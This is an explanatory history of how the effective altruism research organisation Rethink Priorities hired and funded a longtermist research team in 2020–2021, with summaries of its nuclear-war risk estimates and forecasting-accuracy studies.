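# How Rethink Priorities built its longtermism department, 2020–2021

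## What was Rethink Priorities, and why did it restart longtermist work in 2020?

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organisation in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford, who signed his early posts as Peter Hurford, founded it in January 2018. For its first three years it worked mostly on animal welfare. Late in 2020 it hired a few researchers to study threats to the long-term future. During 2021 it began to shift this small department towards AI governance, which means studying and shaping the policies, institutions and norms for building and using advanced AI.

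Most of the evidence for what happened comes from RP's annual posts, its funders' grant reports and its staff's public comments. RP also used the annual posts to ask for donations, so its account of its own prospects may be too optimistic.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, works with a stronger version, which is roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence what happens thousands or even millions of years from now. Many longtermists focus on existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

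### Research for people who give money away

RP does research to help funders make better grants and to help organisations do work with more impact (Rethink Priorities, 2020). Rethink Priorities (2019) estimated that the EA movement allocates hundreds of millions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of working hours each year. The argument is that a small team could do more good by moving even a little of this to better projects than by spending its own budget on projects directly.

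RP had few funders in mind. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest in effective altruism at the time. Its *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (2022) shows that its interests ranged from farm animals and South Asian air quality to biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI. The EA Funds pool donations and distribute them as grants. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), pays for work meant to improve the long-term future, and another, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. RP wanted these funders to read its research and pay for it. By November 2020, it was telling donors that its growth outside animal welfare depended too heavily on the EA Funds.

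RP published most of its research as posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In a public question-and-answer session in December 2019, RP staff said they did this deliberately because decision-makers were most likely to see the work there, while academic publication took a long time and had unclear value for the organisation. *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019* (Hurford and Davis, 2018) set a target of having at least four people or institutions that granted $50,000 or more that year each cite RP's research as a factor in their decisions. RP's 2019 impact survey used less demanding measures. Of 47 respondents, 57% said that RP's work had changed their beliefs. They reported seven donations that it had influenced, and no hires or new charities. RP warned readers not to take the precise results too seriously, given the small sample.

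The organisation had begun as a project of Rethink Charity, an EA group that Wildeford had co-founded. Davis worked on it full-time and Wildeford part-time, while also working as a data scientist. In March 2018, *Announcing Rethink Priorities* described the first six months as a trial and promised to shut the project down if it had no discernible impact within a year. The first agenda covered vaccines, animal welfare and the growth of the EA movement, with nothing on the long-term future. A reader asked whether the team had sought suggestions from either of two Oxford centres, the Global Priorities Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was a leading centre for longtermist research. The team had not, and asked for time to establish a track record first.

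By late 2019 RP had ten staff, or eight full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time people count as one. It had spent about $400,000 that year and published 48 pieces of work. It spent 80% of its time on animals, studying corporate campaigns for chickens, farmed fish, and whether invertebrates are sentient. The remaining fifth, or about 1.6 FTE, went to everything else, including the annual EA Survey, other research on the movement, and nuclear war. RP now also studies global health and development, and its first project was on vaccines. But it had no department for the subject until 2021, when Rethink Priorities (2021) listed a new global health team among the year's additions.

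### Luisa Rodriguez and the nuclear project

RP's longtermist programme grew out of a tentative entry in its plans for 2019. Hurford and Davis wrote that they would like to "start learning how to do work" on catastrophic risks. They were considering quick reviews of organisations working on nuclear de-proliferation, and perhaps some forecasting techniques from insurance. They had just hired seven researchers, including Luisa Rodriguez, who had evaluated the cost-effectiveness of charities and government programmes at GiveWell, Innovations for Poverty Action and ImpactMatters. She had applied to other EA organisations without success.

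Rodriguez led the work on nuclear war that RP began in 2019, under the supervision of the researcher Carl Shulman. Michael Aird, who later took over the project, described its aims in *Overview of Rethink Priorities’ work on risks from nuclear weapons*, posted under his forum name (MichaelA, 2021). The project aimed to find out how much effective altruists, and longtermists in particular, should prioritise reducing nuclear risk, and which ways of reducing it work best. Rodriguez first asked which nuclear wars look worst in expectation, weighing the harm of each by its probability. Four further posts covered a war between the United States and Russia, dealing separately with how likely it was, whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike, how many people the exchange would kill directly, and how bad the nuclear winter would be.

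Rodriguez's readers were mostly the people RP had aimed to reach. When asked in the December 2019 session whether nuclear policy organisations had been in touch, she said that she was talking to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a few similar think tanks but did not think she had meaningfully influenced them. EA funders had got the most out of the series, and several had used her models to compare causes. She had no suggestions for governments yet. For 2020, RP planned to do more research on nuclear arms control, look for lessons in it for AI policy, and study whether civilisation would recover from a population collapse. It was also building ties with FHI, where Rodriguez was a visiting researcher.

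Rodriguez left in early 2020 to become a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, where she worked with the philosopher William MacAskill. She also took a seat on RP's board. Nobody replaced her for most of the year, and the nuclear project stopped. RP later cited her career as evidence that it could find and train researchers whom other organisations had missed. That seems fair, though her departure also showed how little the longtermist programme amounted to without her. The longtermist work RP reported for the rest of 2020 was polling and message testing to help a lobbying organisation, which preferred to stay anonymous, improve the odds of passing longtermist policy.

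Money for the stalled research arrived at about the same time. In a payout report of 27 April 2020, EA Funds (2020) announced an LTFF grant of $68,200 to RP, the third largest of twelve in that round and equal to about a sixth of everything RP had spent in 2019. It was a restricted grant, which RP could spend only on research into nuclear weapons and AI arms control. Matt Wage, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, gave four reasons:

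- RP worked on tractable questions and frequently wrote up its results in public, a model he wanted to see more of in effective altruism.
- People whose judgement he trusted had spoken well of the quality of its past work.
- Because the output was public, it would become clear whether the research was good, so RP could learn faster what was useful and the EA community could learn faster whether to stop paying.
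- RP's longtermist work had less funding than that of most other organisations in the field, and was unlikely to grow without the grant.

Wage did not mention Rodriguez's departure, which bears on the second of these. RP had a solid record on animals, but its published research on existential risk was largely hers. Linchuan Zhang, one of the researchers RP hired later that year, acknowledged this in December, when RP staff took questions from the public in *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)* (Davis, 2020). He said that, apart from Rodriguez's nuclear work, the longtermist team had less public research behind it than RP's other programmes. Her departure weakens the argument from openness much less, because that argument supports trying the work on a modest scale, with results everyone can inspect, whoever does the research.

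### Room for a second programme

While the nuclear project was stalled, RP was becoming able to support more staff. Wildeford had been spending about four hours a day on his data science job and another four on effective altruism. By December 2019, a grant meant to let him stop splitting his time this way had covered half the salary he would need. In March 2020 he joined RP full-time as co-executive director with Davis. In May, RP hired Abraham Rowe, co-founder of the charity Wild Animal Initiative, as director of operations.

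In July RP became an independent charity. Until then it had been a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Charity, which legally received donations to RP and shared operations staff with it. When RP explained the planned split the year before, it said the arrangement had suited a team of two or three, but RP now accounted for a growing share of its parent's employees and budget, and separation would make donations easier to accept. The new charity set up its own board of five.

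RP did none of this specifically for longtermism. When it asked donors in 2019 to fund Wildeford's salary and more operations support, its funding gap (the money it still needed to raise to carry out its plans) was $1.79 million through the end of 2021, including $1.27 million for animal research and $337,000 for longtermism. But managers and administrators serve every programme, so hiring them removed an obstacle to running a second large one.

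By November 2020 RP had 16 staff, or 13 full-time equivalents (FTE), 3 of them in operations. It expected to spend about $833,000 that year, twice what it spent in 2019. It had spent 72% of its time on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism. At 13 FTE, 8% would be about one person working full-time for a year, but the actual amount was smaller because RP only grew to that size during 2020.

### The reasons for a relaunch

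In the November 2020 report, RP described a plan to "relaunch our work in longtermism" and also said it had already restarted that work, with three hires. RP gave its reasons at various points in that report and in the staff session the following month.

Wildeford's main argument was that more talented people wanted to work on longtermist questions than there were posts for them. He thought the field also lacked managers and mentors to train them. RP had received over 350 applications for its research role that year and had turned away many people it would have liked to hire. Not all the applicants had come for longtermism, so the number is better evidence of RP's appeal as an employer than of a surplus of longtermist specialists. Still, RP had some evidence, including Rodriguez, for its claim to be good at spotting and training people.

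Wildeford also thought that longtermists did not know well enough what to work on. When a reader asked the staff to name the three longtermist efforts with the highest expected value, he said the best at that point was working out which efforts to prioritise, and conceded that this answer was unsatisfying. Next he listed research into whether anyone can reliably influence the long-term future at all, and acknowledged that the results might make RP less longtermist. He said this while raising money for a longtermist team, which suggests that he meant the inquiry to be open. Zhang gave what he called a mostly mainstream answer, naming AI safety, protection against existential biological threats, and cause prioritisation. Wildeford thought almost any longtermist subject could fall within RP's scope except technical AI safety research, which he said RP would very likely never do.

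Davis told another questioner that RP divided its time between causes according to how important it judged them overall, as well as the talent it had, the money it could raise, and how much its work would add to what would happen anyway. He also said that donations restricted to one cause generally led RP to do more work on it. By that account, the LTFF's grant itself encouraged RP to relaunch its longtermist work, since RP could not spend the money on animal welfare.

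RP also had better connections by then. In 2018 its founders had not yet spoken to FHI, but they had since collaborated with it and the Forethought Foundation, at times sharing staff and projects. They expected longtermism to add to RP's existing work, and promised not to reduce the amount or quality of its animal research. The figures for 2020 fit that promise. The share of time spent on animals fell from 80% to 72%, but applying those shares to the staff numbers RP reported in each year shows animal work growing from about 6.4 FTE to about 9.4.

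"Relaunch" accurately describes the research but overstates how much of a team there had been. Rodriguez's project had been under way for a year before she left, and Aird resumed it when he joined at the end of 2020. But in 2019 there had been no real longtermism department, only one researcher with a supervisor. Wildeford said in December 2020 that the department had "just recently expanded beyond one person", which leaves out the months after that person left, when nobody had replaced her. The new group still had to write its research agenda. Zhang, who had forecast RP's fundraising for internal use that October, thought longtermism was more likely than RP's other main causes to raise less than it wanted, partly because it had no well-vetted research plan to show donors. By December he thought his figures had been too pessimistic.

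## Who was hired, and who paid for them?

Rethink Priorities hired five researchers in 2020, equal to about 3.75 full-time staff. Three of them, Michael Aird, Linchuan (Linch) Zhang and David Rhys Bernard, formed the new longtermist team. The others were Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who took up wild animal welfare, and David Reinstein, an economist at the University of Exeter who had studied charitable giving. Rethink Priorities received over 350 applications and said it didn't hire more people because it lacked the money.

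### The three researchers

Aird had trained in political and cognitive psychology and then taught at a high school in Australia. He learned about effective altruism in late 2018. In the December 2020 staff session hosted by Davis, he said that in 2019 he had applied for about 30 jobs, mostly research roles at EA organisations, and received two offers. In 2020 he published about 35 posts, many of them on the EA Forum, applied for about 11 jobs and received four offers. He thought the posts had helped by showing employers what he could do, since he had few relevant credentials.

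He joined RP around mid-November 2020, with roughly a year and a half of research experience, some of it at Convergence Analysis and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two small organisations that study the long-term future. Unlike Rodriguez, whom other organisations had overlooked, he had offers from other EA employers that year and would probably have gone on doing similar work without RP. He started full-time, but during the first half of 2021 he went down to half-time and spent the rest of his week at FHI in its Research Scholars Programme.

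Zhang had been a programmer at Google and at the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods, and had led several local EA groups. In 2020 he worked on Covid-19 forecasts with Oxford researchers and with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. RP told donors that he ranked among the top 100 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and among the top 20 on questions about Covid-19. RP did not announce his start date, but he was already forecasting its fundraising in late October. He worked full-time.

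Bernard was a doctoral student at the Paris School of Economics who specialised in econometrics and causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what. He had worked at the United Nations Development Programme and at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. He worked two days a week for RP and four on his doctorate, and said that six days was about as much as he could manage. RP hired him to continue a project he had begun for the Global Priorities Institute, but by June 2021 he had moved to RP's "neartermist" work, which aims to help people or animals alive now or soon. His move left the longtermist team with Zhang and half of Aird's time.

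### Three years of work, on the most generous count

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, looked at RP and eleven other groups in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (June 2021). He wanted to see whether longtermists could use numerical evaluations like those GiveWell makes of charities. He did not get as far as producing numerical estimates, and he warned readers against using his conclusions for real decisions.

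Sempere declined to evaluate RP's longtermist team as an organisation. He wrote that with so few staff he would really be evaluating individuals, and that neither Zhang nor Aird had been there long enough for their output to be representative. By contrast, he thought FHI's Research Scholars Programme, to which Aird also belonged, was large enough for the average quality of its researchers to be informative. He saw RP's good research on animals as a favourable sign for the team's future work. But he thought RP's work on invertebrate sentience was so fundamental that RP would struggle to match it in a new field, and he expected some decline in quality.

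The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had expanded quickly because it did not look specifically for effective altruists when hiring. Elsewhere in the evaluation, Sempere gave RP as an example of an organisation that could not grow this way. He added that a drawback of the Georgetown approach was that new staff might not share longtermist aims.

Zhang responded by working out how much staff time the team would use in 2021. He reasoned that outsiders can judge costs more easily than the quality of research or researchers, but only if someone gives them the numbers. He counted in FTE-years (one person working full-time for a year).

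| Group | Calculation | FTE-years | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2.5 FTE in January, falling to 1.5 FTE by June | about 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Four paid summer interns, two of them half-time | 3 FTE for about three months | 0.75 | 2.65 |
| Charles Dillon, a volunteer | half-time from May to December | 0.33 | about 3 |

The figure of 1.9 FTE-years for employees reflects a team that shrank during the year. In January, Zhang and Aird were full-time and Zhang counted Bernard as half-time, which makes 2.5 FTE. By June, Bernard had left and Aird was half-time, which left 1.5. A team of that size would supply 1.5 FTE-years over a full year, so the other 0.4 or so comes from the months before those changes. The 1.9 also includes work that was not longtermist. Zhang had spent about six weeks on a neartermist project, and removing that alone would bring the figure just under 1.8. He did not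 count anyone RP might hire in the autumn.

The total of three therefore overstates how much longtermist research RP could do. During the summer, the team had twice as many FTE interns as FTE employees, and interns take up their supervisors' time. Zhang said the internship's main purpose, ahead of research output, was to let the interns test and improve their fit for this kind of research and to let their managers practise managing, so that RP could grow later. RP did not plan to take on more volunteers after Dillon, whom Zhang described as a special case.

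### What the team had in the bank

When RP published its plans in November 2020, it was seeking $503,000 for longtermist research, out of a goal of about $1.57 million for the whole organisation by the end of 2021. Over the next month it raised about $89,500 restricted to longtermism. Together with earlier money, this would give it about $121,000 in restricted longtermist funds at the start of 2021. It wanted another $403,000 to $414,000 to cover the existing team's salaries, a share of operations, and longtermist interns. RP also had about $273,000 in unrestricted funds. It was willing to spend some of this on longtermism if necessary, but expected its other programmes to need the money.

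Staff said the largest part of the $89,500 came from a grant recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for several wealthy donors. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $57,000 for RP from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It describes the grant as general support, whereas RP counted it as restricted to longtermism. Tallinn and RP may have agreed to the restriction separately, but neither explained the difference.

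The grant is limited evidence of what people thought of RP. Six recommenders estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant, and the donors decided how far to rely on each recommender. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender was excited about, even if the others were lukewarm. Any recommender could also keep a grant off the published list. So at least one of the six probably rated RP highly, and none objected enough to block the endorsement.

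### A quarter of the request

A year after its April 2020 grant, the LTFF gave RP another $70,000. Asya Bergal, who by then chaired the fund, explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on that round of grants. Unlike the fund's previous write-up, her report took account of Rodriguez's departure.

RP had applied to work on global security (including arms control and avoiding totalitarianism), forecasting, and polling to find both longtermist policies the public would support and better ways to talk about longtermism. Because the team was new and the proposals had little in common, Bergal thought about the application much as she would about funding several independent researchers.

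Bergal had found some of Aird's writing useful. She had not looked at any written work by Zhang and knew of nothing major, but he had a good forecasting record, she had liked some of his comments on the EA Forum, and several longtermist researchers she knew thought he was smart. She was not familiar with Reinstein. She named him as the third longtermist hire, while RP had named Bernard. Bernard's move to other work may explain the change, and Reinstein's research on social influences on giving was also closer to the polling that RP proposed. Bergal found the three new and promising enough that she wanted to pay for a year of their time and see what they produced.

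This seems a sensible way to judge a team with almost no joint record, and Sempere took much the same approach two months later. It fits less well with the polling, which Bergal most wanted to fund because she saw a clear and pressing need for it, while the value of the other work depended on details missing from the application. RP had said in December that its work on longtermist messages would involve David Moss, who had worked on the EA Survey for several years and was not one of the three people she assessed.

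The $70,000 was 25% of what RP had asked for, which implies a request of about $280,000. Bergal guessed that a quarter was the fund's fair share, given RP's other opportunities to raise money. Aird was half-time, so the three researchers filled at most 2.5 full-time positions. If the request covered only them for a year, it came to at least $112,000 per full-time position. RP was offering researchers salaries of $65,000 to $85,000 that autumn, and taxes, benefits and operations could account for much of the difference. At $112,000 a year, the grant would have paid for one full-time researcher for about seven and a half months.

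### Nine interns

The EAIF gave RP a larger grant of $248,300 on the same day, 2 April 2021. Roughly half was for nine research interns (7 FTE) across all of RP's causes. The rest was for research on the EA movement's strategy, mostly surveys of effective altruists and the general public.

Michelle Hutchinson, the fund manager responsible, gave the reasons in *May 2021* (2021), the EA Infrastructure Fund's report on the round. The main aim was to train the interns in empirical research on how to do good. Hutchinson and her colleagues thought the world needed more of this research and had too few people who could teach it. They found Rodriguez's career persuasive, as RP had hoped donors would. Rodriguez thought she would probably not have become a full-time EA researcher without her training at RP.

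Hutchinson's main reservation was that few RP staff had much experience of this type of research, although several had done other research for many years. It reassured her that senior staff readily commented on work across the organisation and that RP also intended to find outside mentors for the interns. Her concern applied especially to the longtermist team, where Aird had been a researcher for about two years and Zhang was new to the job.

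The committee was more divided over the surveys. Some members would have preferred EA outreach organisations to commission this research themselves, because those organisations would then be more likely to act on the results. Hutchinson estimated that filling in each EA Survey took the movement about 25 weeks of work. The fund approved the application unchanged, partly because local groups might use the findings and seldom had money to commission research.

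Only a modest part of the grant went to the longtermist team. Half of $248,300, divided by 7 FTE, is about $18,000 per full-time intern. At that rate, the four longtermist interns (3 FTE in total) would have cost about $53,000, and a separate donation paid for some of that.

### Depending on EA Funds

In November 2020 RP told donors it wanted to rely less on EA Funds, because the funds were willing to provide only a limited share of RP's budget and RP did not want them to provide too large a share. It asked individuals for small and medium donations, and hired Janique Behman as director of development to cultivate major donors and institutions.

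The April 2021 grants brought RP $318,300 from one organisation on one day. But the LTFF met only a quarter of the request it received, so RP still had to find other donors for the same salaries. A funder has good reasons to cover only part of a request, because it can then support more projects without any of them depending on it alone. But this works only if there are enough other funders, and Zhang had been least hopeful about longtermism when making forecasts.

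RP's few longtermist donors and reviewers were not independent of one another, though none of these connections suggests anything improper. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was itself asking the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. Ozzie Gooen, who sat on RP's board, was a guest manager at the LTFF in the round that funded RP, though he took no part in the vote or final discussion on its application. He also commented on Sempere's evaluation. By October 2021, some months after the EAIF's grant to RP, Aird was working part-time as a guest manager for the EAIF.

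### Recruiting again

In October 2021 RP advertised four jobs: a researcher and a senior research manager for longtermism, and a researcher and a fellow for AI governance and strategy. Zhang (2021), in *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!*, gave applicants his own list of reasons for and against joining. He liked the questions, his colleagues and the influence of the research on real decisions. He also praised the mentorship, benefits, work-life balance and lack of bureaucracy, and called the pay decent. RP was fully remote, which he counted as both an advantage and a drawback, since he missed chatting with colleagues in person. His other drawbacks were:

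- Researchers had less freedom to choose their work than in academia, at FHI or as independents.
- RP's style of research was less likely to lead to revolutionary discoveries.
- RP had little interest in publishing academic papers.
- The team had no senior longtermist researchers.

Zhang later withdrew part of the complaint about freedom. After finishing other research, he had felt uneasy about going straight into AI governance, so he had spent his time brainstorming and contacting people about unusual ideas. Aird and Peter Wildeford had fully supported this. Aird said that he, too, had been given plenty of flexibility, and that he expected to have less in future and thought this would be an improvement.

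A colleague objected to the remark about academic papers. He wrote that some RP staff published actively and that RP valued what authors gain from peer review, even if it did not count publications as universities do. He also thought RP allowed some kinds of research that academics could do only in their spare time and at their own risk. Zhang replied that the development economists he had tried to recruit for RP's global health team had seen the weak incentive to publish as a clear disadvantage. He expected this to matter less for longtermism, where more applicants would be effective altruists and fewer topics had an established academic field.

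One commenter pointed out that RP's founders and officers had earned about $33,000 on average, according to its tax filing. RP replied that the filing covered 2019 and that pay had since tripled, with its chief executives by then earning $103,959. Zhang said RP still paid less than some longtermist organisations because its staff did not have to live in expensive cities, most of its past work was on animals, where money was scarcer, and most of his colleagues would otherwise have worked in universities or charities. He personally favoured paying the founders and other early staff more.

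Another reader asked how much good he would do at RP compared with staying at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small organisation that Gooen had co-founded. Zhang tried to quantify this by estimating how much RP's research improved funders' decisions. His estimates of one researcher's yearly value ranged from around half a million dollars to several million. He eventually suggested that a year as a junior longtermist researcher might be worth about as much as adding $2.2 million to the money available to effective altruism.

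His own checks show how uncertain this was. Effective altruists were spending about $400 million a year, and six months earlier RP had employed the equivalent of about 12 full-time researchers. If each researcher were worth $8 million, RP would be responsible for about a quarter of the value of all that spending, which Zhang found hard to defend. He was more comfortable with 1.5%, or $6 million. That comes to $500,000 per researcher, less than a quarter of the figure he gave the reader, although he noted that some research would influence several years of spending. Aird objected that moving a dollar to a better use is not worth the same as adding a new dollar, and after some discussion he was unsure which was worth more. Zhang also put the chance that RP's work was doing more harm than good at over 5%. As a recruiter, he had a reason to give a high estimate, and $500,000 seems easier to believe.

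Nobody in the discussion disputed that the team lacked senior researchers. When asked about this in December 2020, RP staff said that senior researchers were hard to find and that the best way to get them was to hire junior and mid-level researchers and train them. A year later the longtermist team was still training its first recruits, and the advertisement for a senior research manager suggests that RP no longer wanted to rely on training alone.

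## What did the team research?

In November 2020 Rethink Priorities (RP) told donors that it planned to finish its nuclear project, including the question of how far international treaties could reduce the danger. It also planned to write a longtermist research agenda, try to improve forecasting, and use econometrics to study whether anyone can reliably influence the distant future. It would look for better ways to explain longtermism to the public, partly to build support for longtermist policies in the United States and Britain. The new public work in 2021 was mostly about forecasting, and Charles Dillon, an RP volunteer, wrote much of it. RP's main estimates of nuclear risk still dated from 2019.

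### Rodriguez's estimates of nuclear war

Luisa Rodriguez began her account of a war between the United States and Russia by estimating how many nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, because this limits how far a war can escalate. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez, 2019) examines each country's submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The United States had about 1,800 warheads ready for use. Rodriguez expected nearly all of those on submarines to survive, since Russia had shown no ability to find submarines at sea. She guessed that 60% to 100% of those on bombers would survive, because early warning would let most of the planes take off, but only 1% to 25% of those on missiles in fixed silos. In total, she estimated that between 990 and 1,500 US warheads would survive.

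Rodriguez's range for Russia was wider, from 450 to 1,240. Russia had sometimes kept few submarines on patrol, so she thought 10% to 100% of its submarine warheads might survive. Surviving weapons deter a first strike, but they also allow a limited war to become a full one. She therefore expected better submarine tracking to make nuclear war more likely and full-scale escalation less likely.

The number of deaths depends heavily on whether each side attacks the other's nuclear forces ("counterforce" targeting) or its cities and industry ("countervalue" targeting). Rodriguez argued that both countries had moved towards counterforce as their missiles became more accurate, and that neither wanted to invite attacks on its own cities. For Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result...* (2019), she started from a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an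 American environmental group, which estimated that an attack on Russian nuclear forces with 1,289 warheads would kill 8 to 12 million people. She allowed for smaller and larger attacks, which gave an average of 9.7 million. She then added Russian strikes on the United States and its allies, and some chance that either side would go on to attack cities. Her total for direct deaths was 51 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 75 million. More pessimistic assumptions about attacks on cities raised the total to about 88 million.

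Famine could kill far more people than the nuclear strikes themselves. Smoke from burning cities might rise too high for rain to wash it out, and could then block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Rodriguez's view of the likely targets also lowered her estimate of the smoke, because cities contain much more flammable material than the farmland around most missile silos. She expected about 30 teragrams (30 million tonnes), and put the chance of more than 50, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, at about 11%. She thought even the expected amount would cause a famine that would kill 36% to 96% of the world's population. The low end of that range is around fifty times her figure for direct deaths. These estimates depend on the research on nuclear winter being right. Critics dispute both the amount of smoke and the climate models, and Rodriguez accepted that accounting for their doubts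 could substantially reduce the expected harm.

Rethink Priorities' *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war* corrected earlier figures after comments from readers. It raised the estimate of direct deaths from 35 million to 51 million and of smoke from 20 teragrams to 30. The original formulas had contained three typos, and the method had cut off the most extreme possibilities for the number of weapons used against cities. The chance of a severe nuclear winter rose much more than the averages, from just under 1% to about 11%, which mattered to longtermists because they care most about the worst outcomes. The readers thanked in the paper included Michael Aird, who joined RP a year later. One of RP's two chief executives, who had supervised some of the work, later praised the corrections in a personal review and said the series on nuclear war had helped to show whether it was a true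 existential risk.

Rodriguez estimated the likelihood of war separately. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), she put the annual chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. She had three estimates that bore directly on the second figure:

- A study of past false alarms and accidents put the chance of an inadvertent war between the two at about 0.9% a year.
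- A poll of 50 national security experts implied 0.24% a year.
- Forecasts by superforecasters at the company Good Judgment implied about 0.01% a year.

The simple average of the three estimates is 0.38%. The highest is 90 times the lowest, and without the study of near misses the average would be about 0.13%. Researchers disagree about how to interpret near misses, since many false alarms that people caught in time could also mean that the safeguards work. Rodriguez warned that her figures were "deceptively precise". Multiplying 0.38% by the 11% chance of a severe nuclear winter gives about 0.04% a year, or roughly 4% over a century if nothing changed. That is high enough to justify more research, but the real figure could easily be several times smaller.

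### What Aird added

In her update, Rodriguez also referred to posts on wars between India and Pakistan and between China and its adversaries. Neither is in *Risks from Nuclear Weapons*, Rethink Priorities' collection of all its posts from the project. In June 2021, Aird still listed China's possible wars as a subject for research, and a war between India and Pakistan as a "perhaps".

MichaelA outlined a larger programme than Rodriguez had completed. Besides modelling particular wars, he wanted to study uncertainties common to many of them, such as how many people would die for a given fall in crop yields and how new technology might change the risk. He also planned to compare ways of reducing the risk, including treaties, diplomacy and public advocacy. RP had intended to make this comparison in 2019, and a funder needs it to decide what to pay for.

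Nuclear policy already had many specialists, but Aird thought RP could contribute because it would put probabilities on outcomes, consider effects on the long-term future, and not start by assuming that nuclear risk was important or that a given policy worked. He expected to influence mainly people with some connection to effective altruism, who could pass the findings on to policymakers. He also hoped the work would give RP knowledge, contacts and credibility that it could later use on other political and security questions.

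He promised new posts over the coming months. The main public product that followed was a forecasting tournament, which RP ran with Metaculus from 22 June. Rethink Priorities' *Publications* gives a starting prize pool of $2,500 and describes the aim as informing decisions about funding, policy, research and careers. RP's nuclear collection has only two posts from 2021, the tournament announcement and Aird's overview. The collection also falls well short of the plan to quantify how much treaties could reduce the risk. Its only post about a treaty is on whether the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would promote disarmament through legal channels.

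Aird did more research than he published. *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk* (Aird, 2021) drew on a year of work, but he never finished or posted the draft. Aird and Aldred warned readers that they had written *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* quickly and had not checked it to RP's usual standards. In the acknowledgements to a later talk, *Nuclear risk, its potential long-term impacts, & doing research on that*, Aird said he had ended up moving to other topics. ERA's *Nuclear Risk*, a research agenda for a fellowship programme on existential risk, does draw substantially on RP's work and fits closely with a list of research ideas that Aird drafted in 2022. But Aird had only half his week for RP during much of 2021, and the part of his programme meant to advise funders on which policies to support remained largely undone.

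### Scoring other people's forecasts

RP hired Linchuan Zhang partly to improve forecasting, but Dillon wrote its public studies of forecasting accuracy in 2021. RP's page *Charles Dillon* lists four pieces of his work. In one he summarised Metaculus predictions of how much money effective altruism would have in 2025 and 2030, mostly from Open Philanthropy. In the other three he checked past forecasts against what happened. Zhang, Aird and David Rhys Bernard commented on some of the drafts.

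Dillon measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, still averages 0.21 on those predictions. A good score can therefore result from easy questions as well as from skill.

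In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon examined whether forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. The question is important for longtermists because few people have made scored predictions more than about a year ahead. His main source was PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. The version of the paper on Rethink Priorities' website covers 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people.

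| Time until the answer was known | Predictions | Brier score | Score expected if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasters scored better on events more than five years away than on events in the coming months, but Dillon did not believe they were better at predicting the distant future. People probably asked different, easier questions about it. The table supports his view, since at every horizon the forecasters did worse than calibrated ones would have done by almost the same amount, between 0.022 and 0.024. Their long-range scores were better because they were more confident about those questions, usually that something would not happen.

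Dillon found the opposite pattern on 798 Metaculus questions, where forecasts less than a year ahead scored 0.151 and longer ones scored about 0.17. On both sites, people overestimated how often things would happen, and the bias grew with the length of the forecast. He suggested that people are reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible-sounding event that has years to happen. He advised against applying a fixed correction for this bias.

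His next study had a more practical purpose. Few people had answered his questions about Open Philanthropy's future grants, and he was unsure how far to trust the results. For Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, he took 626 yes-or-no questions that had resolved within a year and scored the site's combined forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would improve the score by 0.048, about the difference between a calibrated 73% forecast and a calibrated 82% one. The 95% confidence interval for each doubling ranged from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data were also consistent with no effect.

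People also choose which questions to answer, so Dillon followed 163 questions as they attracted more forecasters. The average score fell from 0.236 with two people to 0.197 with eight, and then only to 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement probably came from news that arrived in the meantime. He concluded that he would trust a forecast by ten people about as much as one by thirty. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the comparison between questions gives it little support, because very few questions had fewer than a dozen forecasters. The question counts in his published breakdown also add up to 825, not 626, and he did not explain the difference. Metaculus repeated his conclusion in January 2023.

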